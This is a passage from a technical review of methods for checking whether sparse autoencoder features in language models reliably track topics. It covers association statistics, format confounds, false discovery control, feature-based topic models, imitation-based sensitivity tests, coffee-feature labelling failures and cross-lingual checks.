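A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, was then tested on identifying the current subject in a text made by joining exam questions from different subjects. The features were the same in every test, and only the averaging changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.79 without averaging, 0.85 with λ = 0.5 and 0.91 with λ = 0.9, which averages over roughly the last ten tokens. With λ = 0.99 the score fell to 0.87, perhaps because the longer average still included tokens from the previous subject.

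Counting a feature as active requires a threshold. *Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2025) sets each feature's threshold at the 80th percentile of its nonzero activations in the autoencoder's training data, so a feature that usually fires weakly needs a smaller activation to count than one that usually fires strongly. Zheng and colleagues use this rule to avoid false positives, but it also ignores the weaker four-fifths of a feature's usual activations. A feature that fired strongly on Socrates and weakly on Los Angeles could therefore look like a pure philosophy feature.

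### Measuring the association

Let *p*₁ be the feature's sensitivity to the topic and *p*₀ its firing rate on other documents, which is one minus its specificity. The simplest measures are the difference and the ratio of these firing rates:

$$\Delta = p_1 - p_0 \qquad R = \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

Cohen's *d* uses the strength of the activations as well. It divides the difference between the two group means by a typical standard deviation within the groups. For groups of equal size,

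$$d = \frac{\bar{A}_1 - \bar{A}_0}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_0^2)/2}}$$

The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random on-topic document has a higher value than a random off-topic one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(A_1 > A_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(A_1 = A_0)$$

Finally, the phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here "on topic" and "fires". If *n*₁₁ on-topic documents make the feature fire and *n*₁₀ do not, and *n*₀₁ and *n*₀₀ are the same counts for the other documents, then

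$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}$$

The table applies all five to two invented features, each tested on 1,000 on-topic and 1,000 other documents. To keep *d* simple, every firing has the same strength.

| | Broad feature | Narrow feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fires on the topic | 60% | 10% |
| Fires on other documents | 30% | 0.1% |
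| Difference | 30 points | 9.9 points |
| Ratio | 2 | 100 |
| Cohen's *d* | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Phi | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The broad feature scores higher on four of the five measures, but a third of its firings are off-topic. Only one of the narrow feature's 101 firings is off-topic. The narrow feature scores low on the difference and the AUC because it does not fire on 90% of the topic's documents. The AUC counts a pair of documents as a tie when the feature fires on neither, which pulls the score of any rarely firing feature towards 0.5. The ratio reflects the narrow feature's precision but not how rarely it fires. The ratio is also unstable, because one more off-topic firing would halve it from 100 to 50, and with no off-topic firings it would be infinite.

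Cohen's *d* assumes that a mean and a standard deviation describe the activations well. Most SAE activations are zero and a few are large, so a few extreme documents can shift both, and features with very different activation patterns can have the same *d*. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* compares whole distributions of activations to avoid relying on a mean, using a score based on the Jensen–Shannon measure of how much two distributions differ.

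Phi depends on how common the topic is in the sample. A feature that fires on 90% of on-topic documents and 5% of others has a phi of 0.85 if half the documents are on topic. If only 1% are, phi drops to 0.36, even though the feature's firing rates are the same. Two domains with different shares of the topic can therefore give different correlations for a consistent feature. The two firing rates don't depend on the topic's share, so reporting both is safer than reporting any single summary.

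### Comparing with chance

A feature's correlation with a topic needs a baseline for comparison. The standard one comes from a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the topic labels among the documents and recomputes the correlation. If the real correlation exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Some questions need a different kind of shuffling. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) asks whether a feature tends to stay active from one chunk of a document to the next, as a feature for the document's subject should. A feature that fires on half of all chunks will fire on both members of a quarter of random pairs, so the raw rate is misleading. The paper therefore compares adjacent chunks from the same document with pairs of the same lengths taken from different documents. For each feature it computes

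$$\hat{p}_{\text{same}} - \hat{p}_{\text{shuffled}}$$

where each term is the share of pairs in which the feature fires on both chunks. It then averages this over the features. If the common feature fired on both chunks in 30% of the adjacent pairs, the difference would be 5 points.

Luo and colleagues made a similar comparison for standard autoencoders. They measured how long the model's activation vectors stayed aligned with a feature's direction after the feature fired. The alignment faded more slowly in natural documents than in sequences made by joining sentences from different documents. Both kinds of text contain coherent sentences, so the difference must come from something that runs through a whole document. That could be the subject, but it could also be the style or format, since shuffling sentences across documents disrupts all three.

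### A correlation produced by format

A feature can have a strong, highly significant correlation with a topic without responding to the topic itself. Suppose a feature fires on 90% of question-and-answer pages and 5% of other pages, regardless of topic. A researcher tests it on 1,000 medical and 1,000 legal texts. Medical websites often use the question-and-answer format, so 600 of the medical texts are in that format, compared with 100 of the legal texts.

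| | Medical texts | Feature fires | Legal texts | Feature fires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question-and-answer pages | 600 | 540 (90%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Other pages | 400 | 20 (5%) | 900 | 45 (5%) |
| All pages | 1,000 | 560 (56%) | 1,000 | 135 (13.5%) |

The feature fires four times as often on medical texts as on legal ones. Phi is

$$\phi = \frac{560 \times 865 - 440 \times 135}{\sqrt{1000 \times 1000 \times 695 \times 1305}} \approx 0.45$$

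With 2,000 documents, shuffled labels would typically give correlations within about 0.02 of zero, so a permutation test would decisively reject chance. That would be correct, since the feature does fire more often on the medical texts in this sample. But the format fully explains the difference. The feature fires on 90% of question-and-answer pages and 5% of other pages, regardless of topic, so its correlation with topic is zero within each format.

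When a topic usually appears in one format, a feature's correlation with the topic may come from the format instead. A larger sample would only measure this misleading correlation more precisely. The researcher has to control for format, either by calculating the correlation separately within each format or by shuffling the topic labels only among pages of the same format. These methods work only for confounds that someone has thought of and recorded. Rewriting texts so that only one property changes separates a topic from its usual format more directly.

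The feature might also respond to medicine on question-and-answer pages and to something else elsewhere. If it fired on 90% of medical question-and-answer pages but only 5% of legal ones, the table split by format would show the difference, while a single adjusted correlation would obscure it. The split table is therefore useful even when format doesn't fully explain the correlation.

### Testing thousands of features at once

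Researchers usually search the whole autoencoder for features that correlate with a topic, and some will correlate by chance. If 32,768 features were all unrelated to the topic, a test at the usual 5% level would still flag about 1,640 of them. The strongest of these chance correlations would also look impressive. In a sample of 200 documents, the highest phi would be about 0.3, assuming that the features were independent and fired often enough for the normal approximation to hold.

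A simple way to correct for choosing the best of many features is to pick the feature on one half of the documents and measure its correlation on the other half. Another is to compare the best real feature with the best feature in each shuffled run. Both methods apply to a single selected feature. For a long list of features, researchers usually control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives on the list.

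In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) does this with knockoffs, a method from statistics. A knockoff is a fake copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but it is generated without looking at the labels, so it can't contain anything about them that the real features lack. Enkhbayar fits a logistic regression on the real features and their knockoffs together. With *β*ⱼ as the coefficient of feature *j* and *β̃*ⱼ as that of its knockoff, the test statistic is

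$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

For a useless feature, the original and the copy are equally likely to receive the larger coefficient, so *W*ⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to luck. The method selects every feature with *W*ⱼ ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest threshold for which

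$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -\tau\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge \tau\}} \le q$$

and *q* is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept.

Enkhbayar tried this on Pythia-70M, a small open model, with 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. These labels mark sentiment rather than topic, but the procedure would be the same. With *q* = 0.1, the method selected 129 features at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a value of −0.158 or lower.

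Enkhbayar's finding that about a quarter of features carry a signal about sentiment applies only to the 512 features tested, out of the autoencoder's 32,768. These had the highest average activation, and the number was limited because the method needs more sentences than features. A rare feature that fires only on scathing reviews would probably have been left out. The other three-quarters of the tested features are not necessarily noise, though the paper suggests they are. The standard knockoff test checks whether a feature adds information about sentiment beyond what the other features provide, so two features that track sentiment equally well can each look redundant.

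Enkhbayar also generated the knockoffs as if the features followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero, so the knockoffs are imperfect copies, and the true rate of false discoveries could exceed the guaranteed 10%. Even a valid guarantee would limit only the average rate over many repetitions, so more than 13 of these 129 could be false. The paper reports the classifier's accuracy, 77.4%, only on the sentences used to train it.

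Controlling false discoveries would not have helped with the question-and-answer feature either, because its association with medicine in that sample did not arise by chance. A valid method could correctly put the feature on the list.

### How much silence proves

Searches also turn up features that fire on the topic and never on anything else. A researcher may then say that the feature is specific to the topic, but the strength of that claim depends on how many other texts there were. If a feature fires on a share *p* of texts in some domain, the probability that it stays silent on *n* independent ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest firing rate that is still compatible with silence at the 95% confidence level:

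$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a feature fires on none of 50 legal texts, that is consistent with a true firing rate of up to about 6%. With 3,000 texts, the limit falls to 0.1%. For SAE features, even 0.1% may not be negligible. A feature that fires on 1% of medical texts and 0.1% of legal ones has a 37% chance of not firing on any of 1,000 legal texts. These limits also assume that the texts are a random sample of the domain, so fifty contracts from one law firm are little evidence of how the feature behaves on court judgments.

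A rule for excluding rare features can reduce this uncertainty, but it brings a bias of its own. Joshi and colleagues score features for topic relevance in order to choose which ones to amplify when steering a model towards a subject. They average each feature's activation over up to 200 passages from the target domain and over 200 general passages from Wikipedia, subtract the second average from the first, and set negative results to zero. Dividing by the highest result gives the score:

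$$s_i = \frac{\max(\bar{b}_{\text{target},i} - \bar{b}_{\text{general},i},\, 0)}{\max_j \max(\bar{b}_{\text{target},j} - \bar{b}_{\text{general},j},\, 0)}$$

Joshi and colleagues exclude any feature that is active on fewer than 20 of the 200 general passages (10%), because a few activations are too little evidence for a reliable score. This rule would discard the ideal legal feature, which fires on every legal passage and on nothing else, so it suits their purpose better than a search for topic-specific features. They also found that coverage varies widely between autoencoders. Their general passages covered 72% of the features in an autoencoder with 32,000 features for GPT-2, but only 39% in one with 128,000.

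The score is relative, so the best feature always gets 1, even if it barely distinguishes the two sets of text. Because the formula uses raw activations, a feature that fires strongly everywhere and slightly more on legal text can outscore one that has smaller activations but separates the two sets much more cleanly. Cohen's *d* would correct for this by dividing the difference in means by the spread.

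### Topic models made from features

The methods described so far start with a list of topics. A topic model instead derives the topics from things that tend to occur in the same documents. The classic version, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a distribution over words. If "court", "appeal" and "judge" often appear together, they will probably form a topic.

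Zheng and colleagues build topic models from SAE features instead of words. They run each document through Gemma 2 9B and count how often each of about 16,000 features exceeds its threshold. A language model removes features that seem spurious or irrelevant to topics, such as those for grammar. They then fit LDA or one of two more recent topic models to the remaining counts. Each resulting topic is a set of features, described by their existing Neuronpedia labels. In a collection of bills from the US Congress, for example, one topic gave high weight to features labelled as legal terms about immigration status, references to government policies, and references to labour conditions.

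GPT-4.1 judged which of two models' topics better described a document. Across eight datasets and two ways of describing the topics, a feature-based model scored highest in 14 of 16 cases. The feature-based models' lead was largest on short Reddit comments, poems and stories. A study with 68 people on two of the datasets produced similar rankings.

This is encouraging but indirect evidence that the labels are accurate. If most of them were wrong outside the corpus they came from, they would describe poems and newsgroup posts poorly. But a topic combines many labels, and in half of the comparisons a language model condensed them into one sentence, so a few wrong labels would do little harm. The exception came when the judge saw the raw labels on the congressional bills, where all three word-based models beat their feature-based counterparts. Zheng and colleagues think the labels were less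 specific than the exact keywords.

The topics found by the feature-based version of LDA don't always correspond to subjects. On the bills and Wikipedia articles, over 70% of them had a correlation of at least 0.5 with a topic from ordinary LDA, which suggests that they were about the same things. On the Reddit comments and poems, nearly all fell below 0.5. The newsgroup posts came out in between, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that the features there also captured stylistic qualities such as argumentation. Features that occur together in arguments will form a "topic" whether the argument is about hockey or religion.

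Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, make a stronger claim, that an autoencoder already is a topic model. They imagine that a document's embedding **D**, a single vector representing the whole document, arises as follows. The document has a mixture of topics *θ*. It receives *N* contributions, and each contribution picks a topic from the mixture, a direction **w**ₙ close to that topic's typical direction, and a strength *λ*ₙ. The embedding is the sum plus some noise:

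$$\mathbf{D} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n \mathbf{w}_n + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

They then make three assumptions. The contributions are very numerous and very small, every contribution from a topic points in exactly the same direction, and the total strengths of different topics are independent given the mixture. Let **W** hold the topic directions as columns and let **a** hold each topic's total strength. With a suitable choice of priors, the most probable **a** for a given document is the one that minimises

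$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|\mathbf{D} - \mathbf{W}\mathbf{a}\|^2 + \beta \sum_k a_k, \qquad a_k \ge 0$$

This is the autoencoder loss, with the total activation as the sparsity penalty. Topics correspond to features, and topic strengths to activations. Girrbach and Akata conclude that features are thematic components that jointly explain an embedding, and that researchers shouldn't expect each one to be a separate mechanism for controlling the model.

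The derivation doesn't show that features represent subjects, because it defines a "topic" as any direction that a document can contain more or less of. The equations would be the same if the directions stood for question-and-answer format or formal tone. The derivation also uses one vector per document, while the autoencoders in most interpretability research process one vector per token. Finally, Girrbach and Akata assume that a quantity called κ is large so that they can replace the actual proportions of the contributions with the mixture *θ*, but they then set κ to 1 to obtain the usual penalty. At that value, the actual proportions would often be far from *θ*.

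Their practical method, SAE-TM, is more useful for checking a feature across domains. It leaves the trained autoencoder alone and learns which words each feature predicts in a particular collection. The probability of a word *w* in a document is

$$P(w) = \pi P_0(w) + (1-\pi)\sum_k B_{k,w}\,\theta_k$$

where *P*₀ is the word's general frequency, π is 0.3, *θ*ₖ is feature *k*'s share of the document's total activation, and *B*ₖ,𝓌 is the probability that feature *k* assigns to the word. The first term absorbs common words such as "the", so that the features don't have to account for them. Because there are far more features than anyone wants topics, SAE-TM then merges features with similar word distributions by clustering them.

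A feature's word distribution depends on the collection it is learned from. Neuron 221 in BERT, for example, would presumably have predicted words about songs in the Quora questions and words about dates and battles in Wikipedia. Learning the distributions separately for each domain and comparing them before merging features into clusters could reveal such a change. After merging, the other features in a cluster might hide it.

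### Groups of features follow a subject better than single ones

Topic models describe a subject with many features, and the way features fire together suggests that this description reflects how they are organized. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through Gemma 2 2B. They counted two features as occurring together if both had an activation above 1 somewhere in the same 256-token block. From these counts they calculated each pair's association with phi and four other measures, and clustered the features.

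Splitting the features into two clusters separated those active on code and mathematics from those active on ordinary English. The code and mathematics cluster appeared with all five measures. With three clusters, the English features split into one cluster for short messages and dialogue, such as chat rooms and parliamentary proceedings, and one mainly for long scientific papers. The first division could reflect subject, but the second looks more like a division by format, since chats and parliamentary debates need not share a subject.

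Li and colleagues also found that features that fire together tend to have similar decoder directions. The agreement between clusters based on co-firing and clusters based on decoder direction was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the cluster labels. Chance therefore can't explain the agreement, but a cluster could still represent a subject, a format or both.

Luo and colleagues tested the link to subject matter more directly, using their autoencoder with memory. For each feature, they identified eight "partners", the other features that fired within 16 tokens of it most often relative to chance. Three groups picked as illustrations were about sports, clinical studies and family. The researchers then joined 256-token segments of exam questions, following each segment once with a new document on the same subject and once with one on a different subject. For every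 feature that had fired in the first segment, they compared its activity in the two continuations.

The partners were more active when the subject continued, and the gap lasted up to 256 tokens into the new document. The original feature showed a smaller gap, and random features with similar firing rates and memories showed none. Because both continuations started a new document of exam questions, neither the format nor a continuing passage can explain the result. Recurring vocabulary could still explain it, since two sets of medical questions are both likely to mention patients.

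A small group of features can carry most of the information about the subject. In the same autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a probe identified the current subject with an AUC of 0.79 using the 0.5% of features with the longest memories (about 80), compared with 0.83 using all 16,384 features and 0.54 using 80 random ones. This autoencoder was designed to carry information forward, so a standard one may distribute this information differently.

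If a group of features represents a subject, one feature's inactivity on a document about that subject doesn't mean the model failed to detect it. Another feature in the group may be active, as one was on the Arabic prefix "al-". An auditor who only wants to know the subject can monitor the whole group. But a group's correlation with medicine doesn't establish the same correlation for each feature in it, and a feature labelled "medicine" that is inactive on half of all medical documents still has too broad a label.

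## Does a feature fire on new texts about its concept, and only on those?

A feature's correlation with a topic depends on which documents are in the dataset. To learn whether it fires on its concept in general, researchers need new texts that contain the concept, including ones on which the feature might fail. Top-activating examples can't show these failures because they include only texts on which the feature fired. For example, a feature might fire on 500 texts in a corpus, all of them recipes. Its sensitivity, the share of recipes it fires on, is 100% if the corpus contains 500 recipes but 10% if it contains 5,000. The top twenty examples would all be recipes in both cases, so they wouldn't reveal the 4,500 recipes that the feature missed in the larger set.

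### Writing new texts from a feature's examples

Earlier tests of sensitivity usually began with a label and looked for texts that fitted it. Tian and colleagues point out that when a feature fails such a test, either the feature or the label could be at fault. Their method uses no label. They run two million tokens of text through the model and collect 15 passages on which the feature fires. Ten are those with the strongest activations, and the other five are drawn at random, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen. Each passage consists of a token on which the feature fires and the ten tokens on either side. They mark the tokens on which the feature fires and give the 15 passages to OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1-mini, which writes ten new ones. The feature's score is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

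The instructions require GPT-4.1-mini to keep whatever the examples have in common and vary only what already varies among them. One feature fired on the word "resource" in programming text, such as a question about the Java equivalent of a JavaScript resource folder. The new passages for it included a question about the resource directory in Flask, a Python tool for building websites.

The method therefore tests a feature on new texts that resemble the original passages. If all 15 passages come from programming forums, the imitations will read like programming forums too, and we can't tell from a perfect score how the feature behaves in medical notes. A low score is more informative, because it means the feature failed on texts very similar to the ones it fires on.

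The method can assess a feature only if it fires often enough to yield 15 passages and still fires on at least 90% of those passages after they are shortened. The second requirement excludes features that need more than about ten tokens of earlier text, probably including many that respond to the subject of a whole document. In the autoencoder that Tian and colleagues studied most closely, only 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features qualified.

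### Clean features with low scores

That autoencoder has about a million features and reads layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 2,061 features scored well, but scores ranged from 0 to 1. A feature's score was almost uncorrelated with how often it fires (−0.06) and weakly correlated with its interpretability score (0.24), which measures how well a language model can predict the feature's firing from its label.

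Among the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of their ten new passages, 23 on no more than two, and 8 on none. Ten passages give only a rough estimate for any one feature, since a feature that fires on half of such texts would fire on two or fewer of the ten about 5% of the time. But sampling error can't account for all 82. If every feature had a true rate of 90% and the passages were independent, only about two of the 1,347 would fire on half or fewer. Tian and colleagues describe "many" interpretable features with poor sensitivity, but by this count they make up 6%, and the rest fired on more than half of their passages.

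The low scores would mean little if GPT-4.1-mini had written bad imitations. To check this, annotators compared 102 texts with the examples for a feature, without knowing where each text came from. Sixty-two were imitations on which the feature had failed to fire, 24 were genuine examples, and 16 were imitations written for some other feature. The annotators, who included at least one of the paper's authors, rated 79% of the 62 imitations "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the genuine ones. They rated only one of the 62 "unrelated". With 24 genuine examples, the 83% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 93%, so the comparison is imprecise, but it rules out that most of the imitations were bad.

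Copying doesn't seem to have inflated the scores. An imitation and an original shared a run of five or more tokens in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for pairs of originals. The position of the key word is a more serious problem. In about 30% of the imitations, five or fewer tokens came before it. Features failed more often in these texts, perhaps because the features lacked context that they always had in the corpus. Tian and colleagues think this may explain three of the eight scores of zero.

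### Lower sensitivity in wider autoencoders

Tian and colleagues then compared 29 JumpReLU autoencoders of different widths for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in those with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. The decline remained after they reweighted the features so that every autoencoder had the same mix of common and rare ones. At a given width, autoencoders with more active features per token had higher sensitivity.

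They repeated the comparison on seven variants of the sparse autoencoder, trained on Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M, with 4,000 to 65,000 features and about 80 active per token. Average sensitivity fell as the number of features grew in all seven, including the Matryoshka autoencoder, which was designed to avoid some of the problems that come with size.

The filters make the size of this decline uncertain. The filter that used shortened passages removed 51% of the features in the 65,000-feature autoencoders and 79% in the largest ones, so the averages for the largest describe about a fifth of their features. If features that fail on their own shortened examples would also tend to fail on imitations, the true decline is steeper than the measured one. The trend held when Tian and colleagues made the filter stricter or looser.

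Features in wider autoencoders tend to be easier to interpret, so their examples can look cleaner while each feature fires on less of the text that resembles those examples. One known cause of these misses is feature absorption, in which a more specific feature fires in place of a general one on some of the text the general feature should cover.

### Coffee, coffins and cups of poison

The imitation test doesn't measure specificity, because a feature that fired on every token would get a perfect score. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes a feature that fires on nearly 97% of tokens, although its label is about discussions of climate change.

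Ronge and colleagues tested features by hand in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The features came from Llama Scope, a public set of autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. Their labels came from Neuronpedia and were written by another language model, o4-mini. The researchers chose features with interesting labels, wrote words, phrases and short passages to challenge those labels, and recorded which tokens made each feature fire.

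| Label | Layer | Behaviour in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "mentions of coffee and related terms" | 18 | fires on "coffee" alone, in a sentence or among nonsense words; misses "portafilter", "ristretto" and "crema" |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | 18 | fires mainly after "cup of" or "drank", even when the next word is "poison"; silent on "coffee" alone |
| "topics related to coffee, including its origins, effects, and cultural significance" | 17 | fires on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa" |
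| "references to coffee" | 29 | fires on the token "coff", including in "coffin" |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | 18 | fires on "exposure" in any sense, including a camera's |

The first feature in the table matches its label best. Ronge and colleagues wrote sentences in four grades of relevance, from quantum physics through cafés in general to a cappuccino in a busy coffeehouse, and the feature's activation rose with each grade. Judged by its label, the second feature has low sensitivity, because it doesn't fire on the word "coffee" on its own, and low specificity, because it fires on cups of poison. The labels don't indicate that the second feature depends on the surrounding phrase and the first doesn't.

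Layer 18 has five features with labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to suit each label and measured all five features on all fifty terms. If the labels distinguished the features, each feature should have responded most strongly, relative to the others, on its own list, but only two did. The feature for coffee's "cultural significance" scored lower on its own list than three of the other four. The test is somewhat biased against the drinks feature, since a list of terms rarely includes the phrase "cup of", but features that fire on single words don't have this problem.

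They observed that some features fire on the special marker that Llama, like BERT, places at the start of every input. The first coffee feature fires on it about as strongly as on text about coffee, and some other features fire on it far more strongly than on any ordinary word. Researchers who measure sensitivity or specificity using the maximum activation over a text have to leave the marker out, because otherwise such features count as firing on every text.

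Ronge and colleagues don't claim that their examples are representative, and they don't estimate how many features fail. They argue that a few failures this easy to find are cause for concern if people want to rely on the method where safety is at stake. That is a fair reason to test labels before trusting them, but it doesn't show that most labels are wrong.

They also steered the model by changing a feature's activation by a chosen coefficient. With the first coffee feature at a coefficient of 2, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Given a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model normally wrote about a coffin, but it used words such as "casket" when they suppressed the "coff" feature. This supported interpreting that feature as "the token *coff*" rather than "coffee".

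Steering with other features gave less orderly results. Amplifying a tennis feature with a coefficient of 1 changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at a coefficient of 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at 5 and hot tea at 6, and at 8 the grammar began to break down. Ronge and colleagues conclude that steering is fragile and that researchers should concentrate on predicting a model's output rather than interpreting its features. The evidence for the odder cases is weak, because the outputs are short continuations generated from one fixed random seed. A small disturbance to a nearly arbitrary choice could have caused the switch to soccer, in which case the switch is little evidence about the tennis feature.

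### Excluding the unfamiliar and covering the concept

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* restates sensitivity and specificity in terms of sets, as covering a concept and excluding everything else. Let *C* be the inputs that contain a concept and *N* the inputs on which a feature fires. The feature detects the concept if

$$C \subseteq N$$

and separates it if, within the data,

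$$C = N$$

Detection requires 100% sensitivity, and separation requires 100% specificity as well. The paper also defines approximation, which requires the two sets to nearly match across the whole space of possible activation vectors, including regions with no data points. Two features can separate a concept equally well in one corpus and still disagree outside it, so approximation comes closest to what a feature needs to stay consistent in a new domain. All three definitions also apply to groups of features, where *N* is the set of inputs on which every member fires.

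The paper tests an entirely unseen concept only on images. It trains autoencoders on vectors that an image model, DINOv3, produced for nine kinds of object, leaving out a tenth, a freshwater fish called the tench. It then searches for the combination of features that best picks out the tench and scores it with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity.

When the training data included the tench, a single feature in a TopK autoencoder reached an F1 of 0.98. Without the tench, the best combination of features reached 0.80. For ReLU autoencoders, F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.74. The combination that scored 0.74 had a precision of 0.94 and a sensitivity of 0.61, so almost everything it flagged was a tench, but it missed nearly two in five tench images. Checking only the flagged images would not have revealed those misses.

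Excluding unfamiliar inputs was easier. In a separate experiment, the researchers added artificial points outside the range of the real data, and only 2.2% of them fell inside the regions for the image classes. For sentences from Yelp reviews, each represented by one vector, the figure was 0.6%. The artificial points lay in random directions and may have been easier to exclude than real inputs about a neighbouring concept. Stricter exclusion also increased the error on familiar images. In TopK autoencoders, it rose from 0.019 to 0.049 as the share of artificial points grew, because the chosen combinations began to leave out members of the concept.

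The tench results concern images, combinations of features and an unusually distinct class, so the figures don't transfer to single features on text. The distinction between excluding unrelated inputs and catching all the relevant ones still applies. If a legal feature doesn't fire on 3,000 medical texts, that is good evidence of exclusion, but it doesn't show how many legal texts the feature misses.

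### A faulty feature or a label that is too broad

A feature's sensitivity to its label can be low because the label is too broad. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which presents a way of getting labels directly from decoder directions, mentions a feature that Neuronpedia labels "lasting, enduring, eternal states". In the feature's top examples, the most strongly activating token is always "forever".

To see how much the label can matter, suppose someone tests a feature of this kind on 10,000 texts. A thousand are about lasting states, and 200 of those use the word "forever". Another 100 texts use the word loosely, as in "the queue took forever". The feature fires on 95% of the 300 texts that contain the word and on 17 of the 9,700 that don't, 8 of which are about lasting states.

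| | "Lasting, enduring, eternal states" | "The word *forever*" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texts that fit the label | 1,000 | 300 |
| Feature fires on them | 198 | 285 |
| Sensitivity | 20% | 95% |
| Texts that don't fit | 9,000 | 9,700 |
| Feature fires on them | 104 | 17 |
| Specificity | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| Precision | 66% | 94% |

The feature behaves the same way in both columns, but it looks like a failure under the broad label and excellent under the narrow one. Narrowing the labels would also make most of the features in the coffee study look better. "The token *coff*" describes the feature in layer 29 well, and "what follows *cup of* or *drank*" describes the drinks feature. Ronge and colleagues object that the aim was to find human concepts, not strings of characters. That is a reasonable complaint about what the autoencoder has learned, but it doesn't show that the feature is unreliable.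 *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a feature that encodes particular wording should stop firing when a paraphrase test changes that wording.

Comparing a test based on the label with the imitation test can help show whether the label or the feature is at fault. All 15 examples of the "forever" feature would probably contain that word, so the imitations would too, and the feature would score well on them. A low score on texts that fit the label would then suggest that the label is the problem. Tian and colleagues found some direct evidence that faulty labels are common. In preliminary trials, they added automatic labels to the instructions for GPT-4.1-mini, and the resulting texts were less likely to make the feature fire, which they attribute to labels that were too general.

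When a feature fails on the imitations, a broad label can't be the reason, because the method uses no label. The feature may be erratic, or it may respond consistently to something that neither GPT-4.1-mini nor the annotators noticed in passages of about twenty tokens. The geometric study allows for the second possibility, since it counts any set of inputs on which a feature fires as a concept, whether or not people have a name for it. Artificial data avoids the problem. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds activation vectors from 16,384 known features, matches each learned feature to the closest true one, and calculates its precision and recall (another name for sensitivity). No list of true features exists for a real language model.

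A label can also be wrong because it is too narrow. For each letter of the alphabet, the geometric study took the most selective feature that fired on at least 70% of the words and word fragments beginning with that letter, in each of 36 autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. The feature's firing matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The feature for *b* also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to respond to a *b* near the start of a word. A language model's description of this feature got an F1 of 0.93 on a test sample but only 0.55 on the full vocabulary. The sample contained fixed numbers of each kind of token rather than their true proportions, which favours broad descriptions. Narrowing the label further wouldn't help, because "begins with *b*" already excludes some of the tokens on which the feature fires.

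Relabelling also needs a limit, because every feature has perfect sensitivity and specificity for the label "whatever makes this feature fire". A revised label has to predict which texts make the feature fire, and researchers have to test it on texts they didn't use to revise it. For instance, the label "*forever*" is based only on the strongest examples, and weaker activations on "eternal" would show that it is too narrow. A better label also doesn't help someone who needs the broader concept. Anyone using the invented feature to find texts about lasting states would still miss four in five of them.

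## Does a feature survive a change of language, script or wording?

A translation has nearly the same meaning as the original but uses different words. If a feature is correctly labelled "diseases" and fires on an English sentence about an epidemic, it should also fire on the Russian translation. A researcher who has checked that the English sentence contains the concept doesn't have to check the Russian one separately. However, a translator may choose words with slightly different associations. Transliteration keeps the same words and rewrites them letter by letter in another alphabet.

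### The multilingual examples of 2024

*Scaling Monosemanticity* did much to raise hopes that features would pass such tests. Templeton and colleagues reported that many features in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fired on pictures of the bridge, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. Anthropic's public summary also described features that respond to an entity's name or description in many languages.

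These examples showed that a feature can respond to a concept across very different forms, but not how often it fails to. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum reply, warned that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had noted that the feature also activates, more weakly, on other bridges and monuments.

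### One sentence in two alphabets

Karne measured how much features change when only the form of a text changes. The test used 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professionally translated sentences, taken in roughly equal numbers from news, instructional books and travel guides. Each sentence appeared in English, Russian and Serbian, with the Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin script.

Each version also had a paraphrase and a random partner, an unrelated sentence of similar length in the same language and script. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the English paraphrases and translated them into Russian and Serbian. Two native speakers per language checked the paraphrases. They accepted 96% of those in English, 91% in Russian and 71% in Serbian, and corrected the rest, usually by changing one to three words.

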